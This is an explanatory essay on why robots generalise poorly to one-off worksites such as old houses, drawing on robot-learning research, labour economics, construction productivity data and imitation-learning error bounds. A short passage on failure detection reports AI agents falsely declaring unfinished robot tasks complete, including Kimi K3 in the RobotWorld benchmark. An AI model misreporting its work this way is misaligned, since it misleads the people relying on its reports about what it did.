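# Why one-off worksites resist automation, and what that shows about generalisation

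## What a one-off worksite is, and what it means for a robot to generalise

A one-off worksite is a workplace whose layout, materials and condition do not recur at the next job. Building sites are the largest example, and a house with faulty wiring or a cellar with a burst pipe is a small one. Robots do much of the work in car factories and a growing share in warehouses, but very little at one-off worksites. A common explanation is that robots generalise poorly. To generalise is to perform well in situations that were not in the training data. Cost, hardware, regulation and liability are rival explanations, and several may hold at once.

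In a car plant, a robot arm makes the same weld on every body that comes down the line. Clamps hold each body in the same position, the arm moves its electrodes to a point that an engineer chose beforehand, and a current of several thousand amperes melts the metal parts together. One body can have up to 6,000 such welds, according to *Literal-Aware Knowledge Graph Embedding for Welding Quality Monitoring* (2023), a paper on welding at Bosch. Repetition on this scale justifies a great deal of preparation. *An Iterative Approach for Collision Free Routing and Scheduling in Multirobot Stations* (2023) shows that cutting a line's cycle time by a fraction r raises its output by r/(1 − r), so a cut of 33% yields about 50% more cars.

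An electrician adding a circuit to an old house cannot rely on such repetition. A beam may block the cable's route, or the wiring may be of a kind that nobody has installed for decades, and the electrician often finds out only after opening the wall. The plan for this house cannot be reused because the next house will be different.

### Structured, heterogeneous, one-off

The welding cell is a structured environment, which means people have arranged it so that a machine works in the same conditions each time. Work is heterogeneous when it varies from case to case in ways that change what the worker must do. An electrician does the same job whatever colour the wall is, but needs different tools and another way of fixing the cable if the wall is brick instead of plasterboard.

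A workplace can be structured in some ways and heterogeneous or one-off in others, and "heterogeneous" does not mean "one-off". A warehouse stores thousands of different objects, but its shelves, floor and lighting stay the same, so a robot there can rely on the layout while it handles the varied goods. When a developer builds one house type forty times, the design repeats but the ground, the weather and often the crew change.

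Vrijhoef and Koskela (2005), in *Revisiting the Three Peculiarities of Production in Construction*, describe construction in similar terms, naming three features that set it apart from manufacturing: the work happens on site, the product is one of a kind, and the organisation is temporary, since different firms and people team up for each project. These features reinforce one another, but Vrijhoef and Koskela conclude from seven cases that a company can remove one and leave the others in place (the paper's examples include modular housing and pre-engineered buildings). A site can therefore be more or less one-off, and builders have some control over how much.

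Sites also change during the work. Fresh concrete closes a floor, a stack of materials blocks a corridor, and a map from the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. *CORNAV* (Ali Pour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a route planner for robots that takes the site's work schedule into account. For the same request, it returned a direct route when no scheduled work was in the way, a detour when some rooms called for caution, and no route when hazardous work occupied the destination. The planner completed 72.2% of tasks with architectural drawings, against 13.0% when it relied on the robot's sensor recordings. The test used recordings from an office and a building site, so it measured planning more than driving. Still, a drawing supplies some of what the clamps supply in a factory, as long as the building matches it.

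### Where a robot's behaviour comes from

A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next action. A robot that must respond to what it finds needs a policy, now usually a trained neural network, whereas a welding arm in a fixed cell can replay a stored path and hardly needs one. In their survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026) write a policy as π(a | h, c), the probability of action a given the history h of what the robot has sensed and done so far and a context c, such as a written instruction.

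Most policies come from demonstrations, from trial and reward, or from a mixture of the two. In a demonstration, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot's arms remotely, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the network to give the demonstrator's action a* a high probability at each recorded moment, by maximising the average of log π(a* | h, c) over the recordings. Trial and reward is called reinforcement learning. The robot attempts the task itself and receives a number, the reward, for how well it does. Training raises the expected value of the sum Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is usually a number slightly below 1, which makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Since practice takes time and breaks things, engineers often train the robot in a computer simulation and then run the result in the physical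 world, which is called sim-to-real transfer.

Both formulas are averages, and for one-off work it matters a great deal which situations they average over. The training distribution is the range of situations a system's training examples came from, together with how often each occurs. A policy can score very well on average and still fail every time in a situation that makes up a thousandth of the examples. Old houses have many such situations, such as a junction box that someone tiled over or a splice that a previous owner made with the wrong tape. Each is rare, but nearly all old houses have at least one. Situations that are individually rare but common together are called the long tail. Some never appear in the training data at all. These are out-of-distribution, a term that means little unless one specifies whether the place, object, task or physics differs from training.

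Atibila, Kamat and Menassa (2026) draw a related distinction in *Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration*, a review of 214 articles on construction robots. They use "learning" for handling variation within known families of tasks, and "improvisation" for handling situations where neither demonstrations nor experience give direct guidance. The boundary can shift, because broader training data can turn a situation that once required improvisation into an ordinary variation. They find research concentrated at the less autonomous end of their scale.

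Much current robotics work is a bet on that possibility. A robot foundation model is a large model that developers train on data from many tasks, places or robots, then use as it is or train further. Many are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements.

### The ways in which a job can be new

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, classify changes to a task by how they affect the robot's policy. They start from a base task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and change one thing at a time. A change is visual if it alters the images the robot receives at the outset, behavioural if an expert would have to move differently, and semantic if it alters the written instruction. One change can be both visual and behavioural. For building work, the most important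 distinction is between purely visual changes, after which the old movements would still succeed, and changes that require new movements. Both kinds occur in house wiring.

| What is new | Example | Does the image change? | Does the right action change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Other wall colour, dimmer light | Yes | No |
| Geometry | Deeper socket box, lower ceiling | Yes | Yes |
| Physics | Stiffer cable, rusted screw | Sometimes | Yes |
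| Object | Unfamiliar make of fuse board | Yes | Usually |
| Task | Pulling a cable out instead of in | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Robot body | Different arm or gripper | Yes | Yes |

Physical properties are awkward because a camera may not show how stiff a cable is or how well a screw grips, and these affect how hard a robot should push or turn. They matter most in contact-rich manipulation, where success depends on the forces between touching parts, as in plugging in a connector.

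Gao and colleagues ran 885 trials with three open vision-language-action models on toy-sized household tasks involving a sink, a plate, a knife and a pot, to see which changes hurt performance most. The models generally handled purely visual changes better than changes that required new behaviour. The researchers suspect that pretraining on images and text teaches a model what things look like in many conditions but much less about how to move. The exception among visual changes was moving the camera, which hurt performance badly. This is a problem for a mobile robot, which never parks in quite the same spot twice. More varied robot data raised one model's average success on changes that were both visual and behavioural from 22% to 48%, but did not significantly improve its success with objects of altered size or shape. Each model had only five trials per condition, and there was one main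 scene, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than the percentages.

Whether a change counts as new depends on the training data, which the word "unseen" obscures. A kitchen with a different countertop and a kitchen with a different layout are both unseen, but the second demands far more. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each test with a named set of demonstrations. If some demonstration matches the test in both its starting image and its correct movements, the test is in-distribution. If the best match shares only the movements, the test requires visual generalisation, and if no demonstration shares the movements, it requires behavioural generalisation. Across 35 benchmark tasks, none of the recordings retrieved from Bridge V2, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, contained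 the exact movements any task required, although the scenes and objects were similar. Some tasks counted as familiar only when compared with demonstrations from the test scene itself.

This standard is strict but coarse. It labels both a lemon in a new place on the table and a wiring system that no demonstrator ever handled as "behavioural", because both call for different movements. The method also works from the starting image and the instruction, so it can miss differences that emerge only during execution, as in a precise insertion, and these often matter most on a worksite.

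### Before and after practice on the job

A robot performs a task zero-shot if it has had no training examples from the new task or place. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a small set of examples from the target task. Transfer is the broader term for applying a skill to a new object, place, task or robot body with little or no further training. A claim that a robot "can do" a new job is ambiguous unless the reader knows which of these it refers to.

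Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* that pretrained policies failed on many new tasks without further training. Fine-tuning a policy on as little as one demonstration was enough to make it attempt roughly the right thing, but on some simulated tasks it succeeded less than 5% of the time. They then froze the policy and used reinforcement learning to train a small additional network to correct its movements. This raised success substantially in simulation, and about six hours of practice also improved performance on a real two-armed robot. The adapted policies largely kept their tolerance of visual changes and became more dependable when objects lay near their practised positions. Tasks that needed a new way of handling the object remained hard.

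Six hours of practice is negligible for a factory robot that will make the same connection for years. At a single fuse board, it may take longer than the whole job, and the robot would spend that time failing on the customer's own wiring while someone put the parts back between attempts. One-off work therefore depends mostly on zero-shot performance, or on skills common enough across sites that practice at one house helps at the next.

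### What "resists automation" can mean

People who say that a trade resists automation may mean that no machine can do the work, that no machine does it reliably enough, or that using a machine would not be profitable. *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026) reports that no humanoid robot is in operation on construction sites, and that the collaborative robots builders have widely adopted mainly perform one specific task. These findings describe adoption, but the absence of robots alone does not show which of the three reasons applies.

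*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a factory trial in which a robot with learned skills inserted and soldered cables on 108 electric motors in a little over five hours. It completed 322 of 324 operations, and both failures occurred because a detector registered a cable as seated too early. The robot needed 159 seconds per motor, against 141 for experienced workers, though its times varied less. The robot can therefore do the work, but whether using it pays depends on wages, the price of the robot and how many hours a day it runs.

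Whether 99.4% is reliable enough depends on the job. If failures were independent, a house that needed fifty such connections would have no faults in them only about 73% of the time. The factory routinely runs tensile and electrical tests on its motors, while a loose joint behind plaster may go unnoticed until it overheats. Wiring rules and liability for fires also determine how much reliability is enough.

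Whether a robot is worth paying for also depends partly on how well it generalises. If setting a robot up for a kind of job costs F, and it then does n jobs without further set-up at a running cost of v each, the cost per job is F/n + v. On a car line n runs into the millions, so F adds almost nothing to the cost of each job. At a one-off site n may be 1, and the customer then pays all of F, which covers the survey of the rooms, the new demonstrations, the hours of practice and the technician who stands by. A robot that generalised better would need less of all this. So when a contractor rejects a robot on price alone, part of that price may be due to its failure to generalise, though transport, wages and hardware would still cost money if it generalised perfectly.

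Each meaning needs different evidence. One success in a laboratory can refute the claim that no machine can do a task, but establishing reliability takes many trials in varied places, and the only proof that a robot is worth its price is that contractors keep paying for it. Labour statistics cover how many people a trade employs and how much they produce, so on their own they can't show whether a machine fails at the work or costs too much.

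## What labour and productivity statistics show about the trades

The building trades resist automation only partly, since they have adopted many machines. The labour economist Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, likens today's construction workers to cyborgs, because cranes, excavators, arc welders and nail guns multiply what one person can do in a day. But a person still sits in the excavator and decides where to dig. Economists have a theory about why people still do the guiding and judging, and decades of figures on jobs and output to compare with it.

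### Tasks that nobody can write rules for

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a worker can do it by following explicit rules. They argue that computers replace people in routine tasks but make them more productive in non-routine work that involves solving problems or complex communication. A routine task can still vary from case to case. A payroll program handles different hours and tax codes for each employee, but one set of rules covers everybody. Variety alone therefore doesn't prevent automation, which becomes difficult when cases vary and nobody can state the rule that covers them.

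Much trade work depends on skill that workers cannot fully describe. An electrician who feeds a cable through an old wall goes partly by feel and could not write down what the feel consists of. Autor, Levy and Murnane class such work as non-routine manual, meaning that it requires workers to adapt to the situation and recognise what they see. Frey and Osborne (2013) note in *The Future of Employment* that this model does not predict that computers will replace much of this work or do much to help it.

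Autor later took up a remark by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A conventional program is a full list of steps, so a programmer cannot automate a skill that the people who have it cannot explain. Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox. A related puzzle in robotics is Moravec's paradox, named after Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Autor prefers Polanyi's version because it explains the difficulty. Programmers can copy arithmetic and formal logic because people invented them as explicit procedures, but nobody knows the steps behind sight and movement, which evolved.

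The two paradoxes explain why skilled manual work was late to be automated anywhere. Picking up a cup, for example, is hard to program even in a room that never changes. Worksites add the difficulty of unfamiliar places and changing conditions, which neither paradox is about.

Engineers have two ways around the problem. The first, which Autor calls environmental control, is to structure the surroundings instead of copying the worker. On the assembly line, which is structured this way, robots fit windscreens to new cars. Technicians fit replacements, because removing a broken windscreen and preparing the old frame takes more adaptability than robots had in 2014. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, used environmental control in warehouses. Its robots carry whole shelves across a flat floor to people, who handle all the goods.

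Machine learning is the other way to automate tasks whose rules nobody can write down. It changes what the theory implies for the trades, because a machine can learn such a task if there are enough examples. Autor reports that computer scientists disagree about how far this will go. Some expect more data and computing power to match human ability, while others expect systems that are right on average but miss the most informative exceptions. Old houses have many odd junction boxes and splices, each of them rare, so the prospects for automating work on them depend heavily on which group is right.

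### How Frey and Osborne scored the trades

Frey and Osborne largely side with the first group. They argue that, given enough data, computers can take over almost any task except those limited by one of three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They count unstructured workplaces as part of the perception problem. In *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, they expect automated workers to appear in warehouses, hospitals and airports long before they appear in homes or offices.

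To turn this into numbers, Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled the 70 occupations, out of 702, that they were most confident about. A 1 meant that computer-controlled equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data, and a 0 meant that it could not. They then described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings. Two measure finger and hand dexterity. A third, "Cramped Work Space, Awkward Positions", records how often the job puts people in such conditions, and they use it to measure how often work is unstructured. The other six concern creativity and dealing with people.

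Frey and Osborne trained a statistical model on 70 labelled jobs. It gives each job a score f(x) and converts that to a probability of automation with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so a score of zero means 50%. They applied the model to all 702 occupations and found that 47% of US employment was at high risk, meaning a probability above 0.7. Their estimates for building work vary widely.

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation |
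|---|---|
| Electricians | 0.15 |
| Installers of manufactured buildings and mobile homes | 0.18 |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 0.35 |
| Carpenters | 0.72 |
| Electricians' helpers | 0.74 |
| Construction labourers | 0.88 |
| Roofers | 0.90 |

These figures are weaker evidence about worksites than they seem. Electricians and their helpers work in the same lofts, but their probabilities of automation are 0.15 and 0.74, so most of the gap must come from something other than the place. The high-risk occupations had higher average ratings than the low-risk ones for both cramped work (31 against 19) and manual dexterity (36 against 22). Creativity and social skill did most to put a job in the low-risk group. The medium-risk group had the highest average rating for cramped work, at 37, but ratings varied so much within each group that this hardly separates it from the high-risk one.

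Cramped working conditions are also a poor indicator of one-off work. A fitter inside the wings of identical aircraft repeats exactly the same cramped job, while a roofer works in the open air on roofs that differ from street to street.

Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled jobs and having it classify the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the labels were the researchers' own opinions, since nobody could yet observe which jobs machines would take. The final model's estimates also departed from some of those labels. Frey and Osborne had labelled both plumbers and waiters as not automatable, but the model gave plumbers a 0.35 probability of automation and waiters 0.94.

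They explain the high figures for construction mainly by prefabrication, another form of environmental control, which moves work from an irregular site to a factory where it repeats. The 0.90 for roofers is therefore better read as a guess that much of the roof will be made in a factory, not as a forecast of robots working on old roofs.

### What has happened since 2013

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two", with the highest-probability jobs going roughly first. A decade has passed, and US construction employs more people than it did in 2013, although the industry was then still recovering from the housing crash. People still do nearly all the roofing and labouring. The low probability for electricians looks right but the high one for roofers does not, and giving every trade a probability of 0.15 would have been more accurate so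 far.

The study estimated which jobs technology might make it possible to automate, and did not claim to predict how many would go. It left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public acceptance. It also counted a job as automatable only if machines could do all of it, which misses the more common case of a machine that takes over one task and leaves the worker more time for the rest. Autor expected this for plumbers, builders and electricians, whose jobs combine technical routine with problem-solving and talking to customers. He conjectured that giving the routine part to a machine and the rest to a person would lower the quality of the service.

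Head counts are also a crude measure of automation. If machines make building cheaper, people may buy more of it, and employment can hold steady or grow even though each task takes fewer workers. A rise or fall in the number of electricians therefore does not prove whether their work has resisted automation.

Since chatbots spread, researchers have mostly built a different kind of exposure score. Some scores rate how much a language model could speed up each task in an occupation, and others count how often people use a chatbot for such tasks. Building trades rank near the bottom on both, because a chatbot can help an electrician with quotes, wiring rules and invoices but cannot pull cable. Low exposure to chatbots does not imply resistance to robots. A spot welder on a car line would also score low, although robots took over most of that work decades ago. The scores do not distinguish a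 physical job that repeats ten thousand times from one that never repeats.

### Half a century of falling productivity

Output per worker in US construction has fallen since 1970, though it should have risen if machines were taking over much of the work on site. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) reports that value added per worker, adjusted for prices, was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Value added is what the industry earns beyond the cost of its materials and bought-in services. Before 1970, value added per worker had grown faster in construction than in the economy as a whole. Manufacturing output per worker rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

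The sector's statistics do not support Autor's remark that a given construction task needs far fewer workers than it did fifty years earlier. He offers the remark as an illustration, without figures. The statistics and the remark can both be true if digging and lifting became quicker but completing a whole building did not, for instance because finishing, wiring and coordination took more work.

Builders also kept buying equipment. Construction's capital stock grew 7.8-fold between 1950 and 2020, compared with 6.5-fold for the whole economy, and capital per worker rose slightly faster too. A general shortage of machinery was therefore not what held output back.

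The size of the fall depends heavily on the price index, because statisticians measure real output by dividing the money value of construction by an index of construction prices. Until 1969 that index rose at almost the same rate as prices in general. From 1970 it rose by 5.47% a year, against 3.37% for prices across the economy, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 2.7 over fifty years. When Goolsbee and Syverson divided by the general index instead, construction productivity nearly kept pace with the rest of the economy. If the construction index overstates inflation, for example because it misses improvements in quality, much of the decline is measurement error.

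They looked for ordinary reasons why construction prices might have risen faster than other prices and found little. The prices of materials rose at about the general rate, wages rose barely faster, and profit margins widened only slightly. They then measured productivity without using prices, by counting houses. Builders completed an average of 2.63 single-family homes per employee a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Because houses also got bigger, floor area per employee grew, but only by about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the whole economy.

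A modern house has more circuits and better insulation than one from 1990, and measuring output by floor area leaves out the extra work these take. Government researchers cited by Goolsbee and Syverson built better price indexes for particular kinds of construction and found smaller declines in productivity, and in some cases modest growth.

*Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) provides another check by tracking the published cost of building a standard 1,800-square-foot house, whose specification changes little. That cost rose 18% in real terms between 1985 and 2021. It would have roughly doubled if it had outpaced general prices by about two percentage points a year, the official average for construction. One type of house cannot represent the whole sector, but the comparison makes stagnation easier to believe than a fall of 40%. Even stagnation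 is remarkable over fifty years in which other industries made large gains.

### Land-use rules and small firms

The same economists extend the record back to 1900. Homes started per construction worker stayed flat until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then fell sharply. During the rise, productivity often grew faster in homebuilding than in car-making, so nothing inherent to houses makes progress impossible. *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity*, a 2025 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that US car-makers went from 4.8 cars per employee a year in 1939 to about 25 by 2020, while homebuilding productivity is back near its 1930s level.

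D'Amico and colleagues blame land-use regulation, which spread in the United States at about the time the decline began. In their model, larger projects are less likely to get a building permit because neighbours object to them more, so builders propose smaller ones. Small projects also keep firms small, because a manager can supervise two sites of a hundred houses far more easily than a hundred sites of two. Small firms then have little reason to pay for new methods, since they can spread the cost over only a few houses. Ordinary barriers to entry would instead leave fewer, larger firms.

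About two-fifths of workers in new single-family homebuilding work at firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% in manufacturing. In the 1960s, the largest builders put up thousands of homes on single tracts of more than 5,000 acres. The median tract in a recent sample of land bought for houses was seven acres. Homebuilders with at least 500 employees complete four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. After 1970, patents per employee rose sharply in manufacturing and fell in construction. Manufacturers also spend at least ten times as large a share of their revenue on research as construction firms do.

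The fourfold gap probably overstates the big firms' advantage. A large builder that subcontracts its wiring and roofing will have many homes per employee, because the subcontractors' labour isn't counted. To allow for such doubts, D'Amico and colleagues assume that only half of the link between firm size and productivity is causal. On that assumption, they estimate that American homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if their firms were as large as manufacturers, and they keep this estimate in the 2026 version of the paper.

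An increase in regulatory strictness about as large as the difference between Atlanta and San Francisco is associated with a little over 5% less revenue per employee across construction firms. That is small compared with manufacturing's ninefold growth. The problem also extends beyond the United States. Goolsbee and Syverson found that output per construction worker fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of the 29 countries with data. Other countries restrict building too, so this does not refute the argument about land use, but American rules alone cannot account for these declines.

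### Why the figures cannot settle the matter

Homes built per worker rose, then fell after 1970, but the fall is poor evidence that robots were tried and failed. Builders made their greatest gains without robots, on tracts where they could repeat a design thousands of times. Losing that repetition could lower output even if no one had tried robots.

Low robot use is just as ambiguous, since a firm may choose not to buy a machine that works. Frey and Osborne cite eighteenth-century cotton spinning, which was at first mechanised only in Britain, where wages were much higher relative to the price of capital than elsewhere. The lack of spinning machines in other countries did not show that machines could not spin.

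Land-use rules and poor generalisation can also act together. Rules that shrink projects leave fewer houses over which to spread a robot's set-up cost, and that cost is high partly because the robot generalises poorly. An absence of robots could therefore be evidence for either explanation, and national totals cannot separate the two effects. Comparing large repetitive sites with small varied ones in the same city, where wages and rules are similar, would help more. If robots were common on the large sites and absent from the small ones, the cost of adapting them to each new site would be a more likely explanation than a general inability to do the physical work.

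The statistics are thinnest on house wiring and repair. D'Amico and colleagues exclude electricians and plumbers from one of their series to focus on workers who put up new buildings, because these trades mostly maintain existing homes. Rewiring an old kitchen adds nothing to the count of new houses or to their floor area. The sector's total value added does include such work, but statisticians need a price index for it, and a price index works best when the same item is sold repeatedly. Repair jobs vary widely, which makes them hard for a robot and makes it hard to tell whether electricians have become faster at them.

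## Theoretical reasons why unfamiliar sites cause failures

Theory suggests four reasons why a robot that works well in one house might fail in the next. Because a job has many steps, a small drop in reliability at each step makes many jobs fail. A slight mistake can put the robot in a situation that no demonstrator showed it. Some conditions are too rare to appear in the training data, and familiar conditions can combine in ways the robot has never encountered. The arithmetic behind each reason is simple, but its assumptions may not hold for real robots and houses.

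### Long chains of steps

Suppose that replacing a fuse board takes 50 steps, that each step succeeds with probability p regardless of earlier steps, and that a single failure spoils the job. The whole job then succeeds with probability p⁵⁰, which is 95% if p is 99.9% but only 61% if p is 99%. An unfamiliar house that lowers the robot's reliability by 0.9 percentage points per step can therefore raise the share of spoiled jobs from one in twenty to two in five, although a test of single steps would hardly detect the change. For 99% of jobs to succeed, the robot could fail only about one step in 5,000.

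Electricians do not work to that standard. They often make mistakes, notice them, and redo the step. Let c be the share of failed steps that the robot corrects. A step then fails permanently with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), and the job succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]⁵⁰.

| Share of failed steps put right | Job success if 99% of first attempts work | Job success if 95% of first attempts work |
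|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 8% |
| 50% | 78% | 28% |
| 90% | 95% | 78% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 98% |

Correcting nine errors in ten (c = 90%) helps the job as much as cutting the error rate of first attempts to a tenth. But c is the product of the probabilities that the robot notices an error, can undo it, and succeeds on the next try. If each probability is 95%, c is only 86%.

Detecting failure is a common weak point. In an early set of simulated trials for *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026), an AI agent controlling a robot failed in 231 of 352 attempts. In 79% of the failures it stopped before its time ran out, because it had used up its planning turns, given up or wrongly declared success. An agent that wrongly declares success will not use its remaining time to try again. In *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark of AI models operating robots, the model Kimi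 K3 likewise described an unfinished block-sweeping task as complete and took no corrective action in the time that remained.

A robot can undo some errors, such as dropping a screw, but not others, such as cutting a cable too short.

A second attempt also tends to fail for the same reason as the first. *Stage by Stage* (2026) combines a vision-language-action model with robot control code. On one benchmark, simulated tasks with delicate contact or tight clearances triggered 5.8 to 9.6 rounds of recovery per attempt, and the robot still often stalled. If a screw has rusted in place, turning it again the same way achieves nothing, so c should count only errors that a changed approach can fix. In one *RobotWorld* run, for example, the simulator rejected a camera rotation, so the model lowered the robot's idle arm, tried the rotation again and succeeded.

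Training on failures can help a robot complete more tasks. *From Failures to Supervision* (2026) tested a planner, the part of the system that chooses the robot's next action, on 21 tasks. Before this training, it completed 54% of the tasks with two or three actions and none of the eight longer ones. Afterwards, it completed 77% of the short tasks and six of the eight longer ones, though eight tasks are too few for a reliable percentage. On the longest tasks, invalid actions fell from 4.25 per task to 0.25, so part of the gain came from making fewer errors in the first place.

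### Do steps fail independently?

The formula p⁵⁰ also assumes that every step is equally reliable and that steps fail independently. Researchers have examined these assumptions most closely for software agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of work explained the agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long.

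Ord dropped this view in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton's analysis showed that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such success curves cannot support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

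Suppose a house-repair robot completes 99.9% of steps in easy houses and 98% in difficult ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Its average failure rate is 1.05% per step. If that rate applied in every house, the robot would complete 59% of 50-step jobs and 12% of 200-step jobs. It would actually complete 66% and 42%, because it would still finish most jobs in the easy houses. Someone who saw only these totals would think the robot became more reliable during a long job, but its failure rate in each house stays the same.

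The robot in the example completes 95% of 50-step jobs in easy houses and 36% in difficult ones. This difference is lost in the 66% average, but it matters commercially because a contractor who could identify the easy houses beforehand would have a usable machine for half the market.

Steps can also get harder when they are part of a longer job. Zhao gave two AI models a task whose steps a computer could check, in a short version and in one with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the same opening steps in the longer version. Much of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists of material that the models had to consult. In *WatchAct* (2026), a benchmark of robot handling tasks, the arm was often badly placed at the end of one step, so the next step failed even though the robot had a correct plan.

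The simple formula can therefore err in either direction. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared it with 23,392 attempts by ten AI models. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks, so the formula predicts it would complete 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22%. The ten models averaged 76% on short tasks and 50.5% on the long ones, well above the formula's prediction of about a third.

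### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

When a robot learns from demonstrations, one error can lead to more, because each error takes it further from the situations it was shown. If it pulls a cable slightly crooked and the demonstrators always pulled straight, its training contains no examples of what to do next, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in the states that the demonstrator visited, where a state is the condition of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. Let T be the number of steps, and let J be the expected total cost of a job, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. If π is the robot's policy and π* the demonstrator's, then

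J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The square comes from two factors of T. At each of the T steps, the chance of making the first mistake is at most ε. After that mistake, the robot may be in a state the demonstrator never visited, so it may get every later step wrong, and there are at most T of them. With 50 steps and an ε of 1%, the limit is 25 wrong steps. The expected number would be about 11 if every step after the first mistake were wrong, and 0.5 if mistakes were independent. With 100 steps, the 11 would rise to 37.

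An unfamiliar house makes this worse from the first step, before any mistake has had consequences, because ε is the policy's error rate only in the places where people recorded the demonstrations. If the policy errs on 0.1% of steps there and on 1% in the new house, the limit for a 50-step job rises from 2.5 wrong steps to 25.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed how correction by an expert can remove the square. In their method, DAgger, engineers train a policy on the expert's recordings and let it attempt the task. The expert then states the right action for each state that the policy reached, including the ones it reached by mistake. The engineers add these answers to the data, train again and repeat. After enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

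J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error on states that the robot's own policies reach, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total grows in proportion to the length of the job. For a 50-step job with an ε of 1%, the middle term is half a wrong step when u = 1 and 2.5 wrong steps when u = 5. When even an expert cannot recover, for example after the robot drills through a water pipe, u can be as large as T and the total can again grow with the square of T, so correction does little to help.

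The method also needs an expert to watch the robot fail, and its guarantee requires more rounds for longer jobs. Like other practice on the job, it is worthwhile only if what the robot learns in one house helps in others. It should help if the robot drifts off course in much the same ways in every house.

### When actions are continuous

Both formulas count each action as either right or wrong, which suits chess moves better than arm movements. A learned movement almost never matches the demonstrator's exactly, so ε would be about 100% and the limits would be useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures how far the robot's movements are from the demonstrator's, and its result is more pessimistic.

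Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which conditions look favourable: the demonstrator moves smoothly, the physical system is stable (a disturbance dies out if the robot leaves it alone), and a learner can match the demonstrations with a small average error ε. Yet for some of these problems, the error when the robot performs the task is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ × ε, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 11 after 50 steps and about 17,000 after 200. This holds for what they call simple policies, which respond smoothly to the present state, ignore the past and have the same randomness everywhere. If the system may be unstable, like a pole balanced on end, the factor becomes 2ᴴ, which is about a thousand after ten steps, and the result applies to every policy learned from demonstrations alone.

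A simplified version of the problem tracks only the robot's sideways drift, x. At each step the drift becomes either 1.05x + u or −1.05x + u, where u is the robot's correction. The demonstrator never drifts, so the recordings fit both rules. If the robot always corrects by u = −1.05x, the drift vanishes at once under the first rule and more than doubles at every step under the second. If it makes no correction, the drift grows by 5% a step under both, so one millimetre becomes more than 11 millimetres in 50 steps. No correction in fixed proportion to the drift can stop it growing under both rules.

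A policy with memory could get around this proof by trying a correction, checking whether the drift shrank, and reversing the correction if it did not. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the exponential growth disappears if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover the neighbourhood of the ideal path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two practices help. The first is action chunking, in which the robot plans a short series of movements and carries them out before it looks again. This prevents exponential growth if the system damps errors by itself. The second, for systems that do not, is to add random noise to the demonstrator's movements, so that the recordings show how to get back on course. Ordinary demonstrations seldom show this, as *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon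 Tasks* (2026) points out.

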